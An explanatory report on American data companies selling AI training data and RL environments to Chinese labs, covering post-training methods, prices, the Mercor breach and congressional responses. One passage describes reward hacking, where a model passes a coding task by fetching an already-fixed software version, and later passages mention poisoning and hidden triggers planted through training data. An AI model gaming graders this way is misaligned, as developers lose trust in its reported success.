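# The October 2026 Report on US Sales of AI Training Data to China

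## What American companies sell when they sell AI training data

A report on American companies' sales of AI training data to developers in China appeared in October 2026. Its central warning was that the sales put US national security and technological leadership at risk, according to *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026), published on the news site Townhall on 26 October. Training data here means the examples, tasks and judgments that an AI model learns from. Data companies make it to order or for general sale, and the largest of them are American.

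### Why web text no longer suffices

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. This stage, called pretraining, teaches the model to use language and gives it a great deal of factual knowledge, but the resulting model does not reliably do what a user asks. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) put 500 mathematics questions to several models that had only been pretrained. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered least often and tended to continue the text of the question instead. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time, and the researchers suspected that Alibaba had mixed question-and-answer pairs into the pretraining text.

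In post-training, the next stage, the developer trains the model on demonstrations of good work, human judgments of its answers and practice tasks. This can greatly improve the model. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so about 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone.

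The web supplies little of what this stage needs. Kannegieter notes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the leading labs scraped most of it many training runs ago. Web pages also mostly record finished work. A company's published accounts, for example, do not show the steps the accountant took or the mistakes a beginner would make, and they provide no way to grade a new attempt. People have to produce this material by hand, or at least supervise its production. In *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Hovde (2025) estimated that each leading AI lab was spending roughly $1 billion a year on such work.

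### Demonstrations, comparisons and scoring guides

An expert demonstration is a worked solution. For example, a tax accountant receives a client's papers and a set of instructions, completes the return and explains each step. The developer then trains the model to reproduce the solution word by word, which is called supervised fine-tuning. This is much like pretraining, but the text is a specialist's work on exactly the kind of job the model is meant to do. It needs only one good solution per task and doesn't require an automatic way to tell good solutions from bad ones. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at startups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. One founder told them that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer supervised fine-tuning because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to get running and demonstrations are easy to add to an existing mix of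 training data.

Comparisons require less work from the expert, who reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The usual formula for the probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

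Comparisons become less useful, however, as the language model changes. A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those that people judged. For this reason, Liu and colleagues explain, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. A lab whose model now writes quite different answers will probably want new comparisons.

The third product, the scoring guide or rubric, is a list of criteria for one task, often with points attached. A guide for a legal memo might give three points for naming the governing statute, give two for spotting a missed deadline, and take one away for an invented citation. A comparison ranks two particular answers, whereas a guide can be used to score any answer a model later gives to that task. Once an expert has written the guide, the developer can use it thousands of times, with another model doing the marking.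 Kourabi and Patel found in January 2026 that people still wrote most of these guides, that the data company Mercor was a large producer, and that some startups were trying to have models write them.

One contract often covers several of these products. The specialists design tasks, write reference solutions, set the criteria for rewarding an answer, and sometimes grade a model's attempts themselves. The work typically lasts at least three months.

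### RL environments and graders

A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a simulated workplace or program in which a model attempts tasks and receives an automatic score. One example from Barber and Denain is a copy of the Airbnb website with realistic listings, prices and filters, where the model can click and type. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, which is the test, program or scoring guide that decides whether the attempt succeeded. In the Airbnb copy, the instruction might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city for certain dates, and the grader would check the model's final answer. A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment more often holds just one.

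Programming was an early field for such environments because programmers already write tests. According to Kourabi and Patel, the makers of SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, began with some 450,000 proposed changes to software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They kept those that solved a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model worked out how to install each program, and the makers ran the tests with and without the programmer's fix. A task was valid only if at least one test failed without the fix, all the failing tests passed with it, and the fix broke nothing that had worked before. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty of the original candidates.

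Developers do not need an American supplier to build coding tasks from GitHub. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 of them, by the same analysts' count. Office tasks are harder to build because consultants and bankers do not publish their files with tests attached. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026), an article arguing for restrictions on the sales, describes how Mercor built one recent evaluation suite. The company had 256 professionals spend five to ten days constructing simulated firms with internal files and working software. The professionals had an average of nearly 13 years' experience and included former consultants, bankers and corporate lawyers.

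The grader is the hardest part to get right. Training reinforces any behavior that earns the reward, including behavior the designer never intended. For example, a model given a coding task may look up a later version of the same software in which the bug is already fixed. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently said that resistance to it was the most important mark of quality. One founder spoke of "many many iterations" of checking. A buyer of a bad environment loses both the purchase price and the computing time spent on training, and the model learns the wrong behavior.

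### What a model learns from one task

Suppose that a model attempts a task eight times and passes twice. The grader gives a reward of 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure. A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. In its simplest form it compares every attempt with the average of the group:

advantage = reward − mean reward of the group

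The mean here is 2/8, or 0.25. Each pass has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training makes the steps in the two successful attempts more probable, in proportion to 0.75, and the steps in the six failures less probable, in proportion to 0.25. The total weights on the two groups are equal, since 2 × 0.75 and 6 × 0.25 are both 1.5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the mean estimates how well the model is likely to do on this task, so a success on a hard task counts for more than a success on an easy one.

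| Passes out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no passes | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no failures |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, as in the top and bottom rows of the table, each reward equals the mean (0 or 1), so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the task, however much the developer paid for it.

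Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step the example leaves out. With two passes in eight, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages become roughly +1.73 and −0.58. Liu and colleagues dropped this step, arguing that it gives undue weight to tasks that a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also omits it. Either way, a group with identical rewards provides no useful signal.

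*DAPO* (2025), a paper by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, shows how much a model can gain when such dead tasks are removed. The researchers published a complete RL system, including code and data. They had the model try each problem 16 times, discarded every problem on which all attempts passed or all failed, and drew new ones until the batch was full. They added their techniques one at a time and measured the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after each. The filter, added last, raised the score from 42 to 50, the largest gain of any single step.

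Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model passes at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model has a 2% chance of passing, the probability that eight attempts all fail is 0.98⁸, or about 85%, and most of the computing time is wasted. The probability that every attempt fails drops to about 27% with 64 attempts and to under 8% with 128. One interviewee suggested discarding a task as too easy once the pass rate reaches about 70%.

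These limits are not absolute. A task that is too hard today can become useful after more training, so one interviewee recommended a mixture of difficulties. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives harder tasks more attempts, which can recover a signal that a fixed group of eight or sixteen attempts would miss. For tasks that the model always passes, *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tried adding artificial failures to the group. This produced a non-zero advantage, but the paper found that a larger advantage did not lead to better performance. A task with a sound grader and a pass rate in the useful range is worth far more than one without, and data companies offer a supply of such tasks.

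Chinese researchers published both GRPO and DAPO, so Chinese developers don't need to buy the training method. They hardly need to buy mathematics tasks either. The DAPO team collected about 17,000 problems from the web and from competition pages, and had a language model rephrase them so every answer was a whole number that a simple program could check. But one founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics transfers less well to other abilities, and demand has been moving towards longer coding projects and office work, where tasks and graders take much more labor to make.

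### Custom and off-the-shelf data

Data companies sell data in two ways. One is custom data, which is made for a single customer. A lab finds that its model fails at some kind of task, describes the problem, and orders demonstrations or environments to fix it. The lab then trains the model on them, tests it, and returns with another request. Hovde points out that the supplier can learn a lot from these requests about the models its customers are developing and the abilities they are trying to improve. *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026), a statement from the data company Scale AI, likewise describes the data as reflecting the priorities of the labs that commissioned it.

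Off-the-shelf data is a finished dataset or environment that a company sells to several customers. A replica of a workplace chat program, for example, takes months of skilled work to build but almost no effort to duplicate. Unless a contract forbids it, the company can sell the same replica to one lab and later to its rival, and the first lab loses only its head start.

Prices reflect the value of that head start. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A seller would therefore need four or five non-exclusive customers to match the income from one exclusive customer. The United States has only a handful of large AI labs, so a few more buyers abroad could make that number much easier to reach. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack, the workplace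 chat program, costs around $300,000. Individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000. Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task in RL training, which gives buyers good reason not to economise on quality.

It is unclear what share of sales is exclusive. Kourabi and Patel believed in January 2026 that most of the environment startups worked under exclusive contracts, while Barber and Denain describe both exclusive and non-exclusive sales without giving shares. An exclusive contract can keep a particular dataset from a second buyer, but the seller can still use its recruiters, quality checks and experience of what makes a good task to serve the next customer.

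Resale may matter more for labs that are behind, because a task's difficulty depends on the model. As the worked example shows, a task that a leading model now passes eight times out of eight is worthless to that model's developer, but a weaker model may pass it twice and learn from it. An older off-the-shelf environment that is nearly exhausted for a leading lab can therefore still suit a weaker one. The seller will not necessarily know how a lab uses an environment. The lab may use it for RL, for testing, or to collect demonstrations, saving the successful attempts and training another model to imitate them. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard" to determine how customers divided their use.

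### How training data differs from Americans' personal data

The US government was already worried about a different kind of data reaching China. Bulk records of Americans' movements, health or genes can help a foreign government identify, follow or put pressure on individuals. By April 2025, as Dagher recounts, the Justice Department had written rules that prohibit or restrict the sale of such records to China. Those rules explicitly exclude data "that does not relate to an individual", and much AI training data fits that description. A simulated bank with invented clients, for example, exposes no one's private life. The concern with such data is what a Chinese model may be able to do after training on it.

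The same company can hold both kinds. On 30 March 2026 a hacking group, Lapsus$, claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor, allegedly including contractors' profiles, identifying information and video interviews, as well as source code and other trade secrets. Writing shortly afterwards, Kannegieter set aside the contractors' privacy to consider what the theft might mean for competition with China, and acknowledged that no one outside knew how much training data had been taken. A single product can also contain both kinds. Radiologists' labels on X-ray images, one of Hovde's examples of what the industry sells, are expert judgments, but the images came from patients. Removing every patient's name would address only the privacy problem, because the labels would be just as useful for training a model.

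### The main data companies

Dagher cites one industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market. The best-known firms entered the business in different ways.

According to Contrary Research, Edwin Chen left Twitter in 2020 and started Surge AI with his own savings after years of struggling to get high-quality human-labelled data. Kourabi and Patel put Surge's annual revenue at close to $1 billion and thought that it also sold to Chinese labs. Mercor, which Kannegieter describes as a $10 billion startup, uses its hiring platform to find doctors, lawyers, bankers and other specialists, and turns their work into datasets. Turing started out supplying technical staff, according to *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, and now sells training data and copies of websites in which models practise. Handshake built a job network for students and graduates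 and recruits from it for AI work. Several dozen younger firms, such as Mechanize, specialise in RL environments. Most of them have fewer than 20 employees and between one and three customers.

Scale AI was historically among the largest suppliers to American labs, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. In 2025 Meta bought a 49% stake for about $14 billion, and several rival labs largely stopped using Scale because they feared Meta would see what they were ordering. On 5 December 2026 Fenkell wrote that Scale has a long-standing policy of not selling data to Chinese labs and has turned down revenue because of it.

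## The first warnings, September 2025 to June 2026

Scale's refusal to sell to Chinese labs was company policy, and in 2025 few people in Washington were asking what its competitors did. Officials who wanted to slow Chinese AI concentrated on chips. The White House's AI Action Plan did call high-quality training data a national strategic asset in July 2025, as Dagher himself notes, so his September 2026 claim that policymakers "completely ignore" data providers is a little too strong. In September 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a paper on the data industry aimed at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

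### A white paper for the Commerce Department

Hovde started from the idea that AI models are built from compute (the processing power that chips provide), algorithms and data. Export controls already covered the most advanced chips, and she wanted BIS to begin watching the companies that supply the data. She took her figure of roughly $1 billion a year for each leading lab from a June 2025 Time article about Meta's investment in Scale.

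She named three risks. A foreign competitor might invest in an American data company and so obtain specialised datasets and secrets from the company's client labs. American labs might depend on a supplier that a rival country controls, which could withhold data or poison it by adding faulty examples to make a model misbehave. Finally, foreign companies might take over the world market. She expected the biggest firms in that market to keep growing because each partnership brings them more data to offer the next customer.

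All of these concern foreign companies as investors, suppliers or competitors. Hovde discussed foreign companies as customers mainly in the paper's last two paragraphs, where she described American sales of data and tools abroad as common. She wrote that a number of US companies ran labelling operations in China specifically to serve the Chinese market. The Chinese government offered cheap loans and office space, and its rules sometimes required Chinese AI companies to use data processed on the mainland. A spreadsheet published with the paper listed data companies and their customers, but the paper itself gave no figure for sales to China.

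Her requests to BIS were much firmer on investment than on sales. She wanted to require foreign investors in American data companies to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews such deals for security risks. She also wanted BIS to use its powers over foreign technology suppliers if a company under a rival's control became important to American AI. She acknowledged that much of the sales activity lay outside the bureau's authority, but thought existing export controls might cover some of it. Some datasets might contain controlled know-how, as a set of worked solutions for servicing a restricted chipmaking machine presumably would. The software that data companies sell alongside their datasets might also fall under the controls. She asked BIS to get to know the companies, teach them the rules and assess whether sophisticated data-management software needed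 new controls.

She did not ask for a ban on selling data to Chinese labs. Her third risk, that American companies unable to sell abroad may lose the market to foreign rivals, is an argument against a broad ban. She generally advised encouraging data-sharing with most foreign partners but keeping competitor nations out of the data work behind cutting-edge models. It is unclear whether she would have counted a Chinese lab's purchase of a finished dataset as part of that work.

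### The SemiAnalysis claim

On 6 January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote that they "think" Surge was selling to the Chinese companies Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. They also wrote that they "believe" access to RL environments "played a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

They gave little evidence for the claim. It takes up three sentences of a long article on how labs train models and buy data, and they cite no contract, price or source. Their only supporting argument is that when a developer advertises better work in PowerPoint or Excel, the improvement comes directly from additional RL training. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that Surge supplied the RL environments. The labs could have built them themselves or bought them from someone else. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, might also have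 produced some of the same skills.

The claim also doesn't make clear what Surge was supposed to have sold. Its first sentence doesn't name a product, and its second refers to "these RL environments". Elsewhere in the article, Kourabi and Patel treat Surge mainly as a company through which labs hire experts, and they leave it out of their list of environment builders. This may only be loose writing, but demonstrations or scoring guides would be a different product from a working environment.

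The analysts also thought that most Chinese labs were still at an early stage of scaling up RL, and that the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models was using only about 5% as much computing for post-training as for pretraining. This would limit how much difference the purchased environments could make, though the analysts believed that Google had used a similarly small share for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also reported that Chinese venture capital firms were trying to set up local data companies that would undercut Western prices. If so, American sellers might lose these customers.

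The claim may still be true. Kourabi and Patel describe in some detail what the American labs buy and how they manage their suppliers, so they may well have had sources they could not name. But readers in January had only their word for it. Checking the claim would require purchase records and a comparison of models trained with and without the data.

In September Dagher introduced the claim as something experts had "long speculated". In the same sentence, however, he omitted SemiAnalysis's "we think" and "we believe", saying it had written that Surge "sells training environments" to the two labs and that the access had played a huge part in the models' progress.

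### How hackers reached Mercor

In March 2026 a theft from Mercor raised the possibility that a Chinese developer could get American training data without the seller's consent. The attack started with a security tool called Trivy and reached Mercor in two steps.

Trivy scans software for weaknesses. Its users included the makers of LiteLLM, a free program that connects other software to AI services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A hacking group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy and apparently used it to steal a LiteLLM maintainer's login for PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python packages. The group could then publish its own versions of LiteLLM under the real name.

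It published two. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and stayed up for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives the date as 27 March, but LiteLLM was already posting updates about the attack on 25 March.

The Next Web puts LiteLLM's downloads at 97 million a month. At that rate, there would have been about 90,000 in those 40 minutes, though not all would have fetched the newest version. The malicious code searched each computer for passwords and access keys, including those for cloud storage and databases. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that imitated LiteLLM's own. In the second of the two versions, the code ran every time any Python program started, whether or not that program used LiteLLM. Some victims had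 never chosen to install LiteLLM, because other packages installed it automatically. Companies that had set their systems to stay on an earlier version were safe.

An intruder with stolen keys can enter a company's systems much as an employee would. The extortion gang Lapsus$, not TeamPCP, claimed to have Mercor's files. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that outsiders did not know how the gang had obtained them. Security researchers thought the two groups had recently begun to work together. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. It was the first of them to officially confirm a breach, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks such attacks.

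### What the hackers took and how customers reacted

The Next Web used court filings and the hackers' statements to break down the claimed four terabytes into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. These add up to slightly more than four terabytes, which leaves no obvious room for a large separate store of training data. But text takes up very little space, and ten thousand written tasks of 100 kilobytes each would fill only one gigabyte. The source code could also have included environments and graders.

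Mercor's internal messages may have worried its customers as much as any dataset. The samples Lapsus$ published included what looked like Slack conversations and support tickets, and Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Such material could show a competitor how a lab selects data and what instructions it gives to experts. Mercor worked for several rival labs at once, so one theft might have exposed all of them.

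Meta stopped its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. By 4 April Anthropic had made no public comment, and The Next Web reported that Google was thought to be assessing the damage. On 1 April a resident of Hawaii filed a class action against Mercor, alleging that poor security had put more than 40,000 people at risk of identity theft.

Mercor (2026) published its findings on 25 June, after an investigation with Google's security company Mandiant and other specialists. It reported that the breach had affected sensitive information of "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. That is compatible with the lawsuit's figure of 40,000 people, which would be 0.8% of five million. The company wrote that the effect on customers had also been very limited, because many of them have the work done on their own platforms. This explanation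 is plausible for at least one large customer, since Kourabi and Patel had reported in January that OpenAI runs its contractors' data through an internal platform called Feather.

In its statement, Mercor did not address the claim about source code or describe the customer information that had leaked. It added that all the frontier labs had increased their work with the company in recent months, but did not name them or mention Meta's pause.

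### Whether the breach devalued specialised data

Kannegieter, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in April, concluded that a buyer could get the stolen files for a tiny fraction of what they had cost to make, if they covered a substantial share of Mercor's projects. A collection of the company's data was reportedly on offer for $1 million, and the hackers were willing to sell it to more than one buyer. Mercor was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day, so the asking price equaled about 16 hours of their wages.

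Kannegieter thought distillation made the problem worse. Anthropic had recently accused Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek of copying abilities from its Claude models on a large scale. A Chinese developer that could both distill American models and obtain stolen expert data would have a much smaller gap to close, and he described the American advantage in specialised data as "rapidly vanishing". He also worried that labs would have less reason to pay for custom datasets if thieves would soon offer them to everyone else.

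The asking price is weak evidence for this. Stolen files can be useful and still sell cheaply, because the buyer takes a legal risk, cannot easily check the contents and knows that rivals may buy the same files. Kannegieter, who did not know how much training data had leaked, thought later thefts might matter more than this one. He expected Chinese companies to try to get the data but offered no evidence that any had done so.

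Demand for Mercor's work does not seem to have suffered either. In Sequoia Capital's undated interview *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the interviewer said Mercor's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months. Much of that growth probably came after the breach, since Kannegieter had cited a figure of $1 billion just after it. This makes sense if the labs value a continuing supply of harder tasks. Older tasks can still suit a lab that is further behind, so a theft could help Chinese developers catch up without reducing American demand.

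Kannegieter recommended stronger export controls to protect the advantage in chips, because the advantage in data was less secure. He also wanted the federal government to help data companies defend themselves, as the National Security Agency already does for military contractors. Neither measure would affect an ordinary sale of data. He noted that China had its own data companies but did not discuss Chinese labs buying from American ones, although SemiAnalysis had described such purchases three months earlier.

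### Congress and the US-China commission in April 2026

The same gap appears in the House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, published on 16 April 2026. Under legal purchases, it covers chipmaking equipment, AI chips and the use of American chips through data centers abroad, and under theft, it covers smuggling, shell companies, the servicing of restricted machines and distillation. None of its eight findings concerns commercial training data.

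The way the House Select Committee on China described the AI industry helps explain the omission. Hovde had counted data as one of three ingredients. The committee instead described AI as a stack of layers, in which equipment makes chips, chips support the software for building models, and models power applications. The stack has no layer for data, so the question of who sells data has no obvious place in it.

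Both Chinese companies that SemiAnalysis had named do appear in the report, but for other reasons. The committee repeated Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted over 16 million exchanges with its models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It recommended that BIS consider all three for the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. It cited as a precedent Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, which BIS had added in January 2025. The committee also proposed treating distillation as a controlled transfer of technology when the developer gets around access restrictions, uses false or unauthorised credentials, or breaks the model owner's terms. An agreed sale of training data would meet none of these conditions, because the seller consents.

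Congress was moving quickly on the subjects the committee did cover. The following week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a package of export-control bills that included the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, as recorded in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*.

On 30 April the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, held a hearing on China's strategy for acquiring data. The two co-chairs opened by discussing hacked government personnel files, genetic databases and the tracking of individuals through their phones and purchases, according to the transcript, *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026). In their opening statements, neither they nor the three witnesses on the first panel mentioned American companies selling AI training data to Chinese labs.

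One witness, Lohn (2026), came close to warning about sales of AI training data in his written testimony, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*. He included buying compiled data from vendors among the ways China acquires American technology and sensitive information. He gave no example, and the phrase fits brokers of personal records at least as well as it fits Surge or Mercor. In AI specifically, he said China might want to steal trained models, the methods and know-how for training them, and chips. He discussed distillation at length but did not mention the expert-made data used in post-training.

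Lohn argued that the Chinese government was wary of relying on American AI, partly because a developer can hide a trigger that changes a model's behavior. Studies had found that as few as 250 documents in the training data are enough to plant one. Hovde had worried about American labs buying poisoned data from abroad. A Chinese lab that trains on an American company's data takes the same risk, so it has a reason to prefer domestic suppliers once they are good enough.

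Nigel Cory, a trade adviser on the same panel, spoke more directly about training data than any other witness, but he focused on data for robots. Developers cannot scrape this data from the web, so they have to record machines performing tasks over and over. By his account, China had built more than 40 state-funded centers for this purpose and required a common format, so that one company's recordings could train another's robots. He was concerned that American companies had too little of this kind of data, and he wanted the United States to set up a shared facility of its own.

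## The reported sales to Chinese labs and the reaction in Congress, July and August 2026

In July 2026, a few months after the commission's hearing, a Chinese model called Kimi K3 caused alarm in the United States. Its developer, Moonshot, was one of the two companies that Kourabi and Patel believed were buying from Surge. *The $500M Side Door*, an issue of the AI newsletter Roko's Basilisk, reported that K3 beat the models just below Anthropic's and OpenAI's best on coding tests. K3 made it more pressing to know what Chinese labs were buying from American suppliers, but the newsletter gives no evidence that American data went into it, and the SemiAnalysis claim concerned an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

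### What Forbes reported

On 5 August Forbes published an investigation by Anna Tong that named companies in the trade and reported the sums involved. It described how salespeople from the largest American data companies went to a machine learning conference in Seoul expecting to meet their usual American customers, and found Chinese labs with lists of data they wanted to buy. Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems.

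A request for data does not show that a sale took place. This distinction matters most for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same skills. ChinaTalk investigated the trade again in November and warned of this dual-use risk. But it did not establish that any of the reported sales involved cybersecurity or biology, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

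Of the four sellers, Forbes had the most evidence on Mercor, which earned about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs and had hired a manager for customers in the region. Forbes linked the company to Tencent and described messages that suggested purchases by an Alibaba employee, though it did not identify the product. ChinaTalk later reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold RL environments for software engineering to Alibaba.

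AfterQuery, a younger company, had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Roko's Basilisk gives no sum for Surge and relays only that the company's chief executive, Edwin Chen, had traveled to China to meet lab executives. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, a New York Post article (King, 2026), includes Turing among the four companies reported to have done business with Chinese labs, but does not give a sum or name a product.

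Mercor declined to comment to Forbes, and AfterQuery and Surge replied that they do not disclose their customers. The newsletter points out that none of them denied the sales, but a company that never names its customers would give the same answer whether or not the reports were right.

Scale had faced the same choice in 2024, when it walked away from a deal with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, on national security grounds.

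### New products or resold ones

The standardised datasets that Forbes described are off-the-shelf data. They may save a Chinese lab time on testing different approaches to training. Much of what the lab pays for is knowledge of which tasks are worth setting and how to grade them.

Roko's Basilisk gives two accounts of where these products come from. In the first, a data company develops methods on custom projects for OpenAI or Anthropic, then uses them to make a standard package. In the second, the company builds a dataset for one lab and resells it. The difference matters to the American labs because an exclusive contract would forbid the resale but not the reuse of methods. The Forbes reporting on standardised datasets fits the first account at least as well as the second.

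The newsletter also argues that the sellers depend on the trade for part of their business, so only a rule can end it. Mercor's accounts give this limited support. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, summarises figures from a Mercor financial document that The Information reported on in July. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, and Meta had not resumed the work it suspended after the March breach. Roughly two-thirds of revenue went to contractors. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after such direct costs, was 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

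A company in that position has good reason to want more customers and a product it can sell more than once. But Mercor is growing quickly and does not depend on a customer group that brings in 2% of its revenue. It expected most of its diversification to come from other customers, and told investors that AI startups and large companies outside the AI industry would bring in more revenue than foundation-model companies by 2028. The newsletter's argument may be stronger for AfterQuery, where $50 million could be a substantial part of total revenue.

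### Where the $500 million figure comes from

According to Forbes, the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. Two entrepreneurs in the data business gave Forbes this estimate, which they had received from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The executives presumably knew their own companies' budgets but would have had to guess at those of the other four. People who sell data also have some interest in the market looking large, particularly when they are raising money.

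The estimate covers data labelling in general, as EconoTimes notes, and Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments. It could therefore include much routine work, such as marking objects in images or checking transcriptions, which few people would regard as a threat to American leadership. The New York Post left out most of these qualifications when it repeated the figure at the end of August. King wrote that the six labs had "dished out" roughly $500 million a year, and credited Forbes.

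### How much of it the known sales explain

Figures for Chinese business are available for only two of the four sellers. AfterQuery's is at least $50 million. Mercor's was 2% of its revenue in the second quarter. Applying that share to its $2 billion annual rate gives $40 million, but this is probably too high, because the annual rate is June's revenue multiplied by twelve and the company was smaller in April than in June.

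The first-half total of $614 million allows a better estimate. Since revenue was rising, the second quarter should have brought in at least half of that, or $307 million. A reasonable upper limit is $500 million, which is three months at June's rate. Two percent of the quarter's revenue is therefore roughly $6 million to $10 million, or about $25 million to $40 million a year.

| Seller | Yearly sales to Chinese labs |
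|---|---|
| AfterQuery | at least $50 million |
| Mercor | about $25–40 million |
| Surge, Turing and all others | up to $410–425 million |
| Forbes's estimate for six labs | about $500 million |

More than four-fifths of the estimate remains unaccounted for. Surge is the obvious candidate because of its size. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion, well above Kourabi and Patel's figure. To account for all of the remainder, Surge would have to earn the equivalent of about 30% of that revenue from Chinese labs. This is possible, but it would make China one of Surge's main markets, and no known Forbes reporting points to business on that scale. If the share were 10%, Surge's Chinese sales would be $140 million, and at least $270 million might still be unexplained.

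Some of the gap may come from companies that Forbes did not single out. In November, ChinaTalk linked five more companies to work for Chinese labs: Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. Its evidence was stronger for some than for others, and it gave no sales figures that would close the gap. Routine labelling could account for more. ARI (2025), the group that published Hovde's paper, described the data company Sapien as based in San Francisco, with labellers around the world, particularly in China. If the executives counted work by companies like this as American, their total could be much larger than the sales of expert-made data.

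The estimate may also be too high. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) about the country's trade in training data, gives a much smaller figure. It puts China's core budget for high-end data at between just over 1 billion and 2 billion yuan, or roughly $160 million to $300 million. That budget presumably covers Chinese suppliers as well as American ones. The article doesn't explain how it reached the figure, so it can't settle whether the estimate is too high.

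The two estimates can both be right if they measure different things. In that case, the high-end data sales that worry people in Washington would be no more than about $300 million of the $500 million, and less if Chinese suppliers took a good part of the budget. AfterQuery and Mercor's combined $75 million to $90 million would be quite large by comparison.

### What $83 million buys a Chinese lab

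Divided equally among six labs, $500 million is about $83 million each, one-twelfth of the roughly $1 billion a year that Hovde estimated a leading American lab was spending in 2025. The real gap is probably wider because American spending has grown since then. Mercor's first-half revenue, for instance, was 70% higher than a year earlier.

An equal division is unlikely, however, because ByteDance earns an estimated $4 billion of the $11 billion that six Chinese companies make from AI each year, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026). If these are the six labs Forbes meant, they spend about 4.5% of their AI revenue on American data. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn an estimated $105 billion, so spending $1 billion each would take less than 2% of their combined revenue. The Chinese labs would be spending a larger share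 of their AI revenue for much less data, though ByteDance and Alibaba can also draw on profits from their other businesses.

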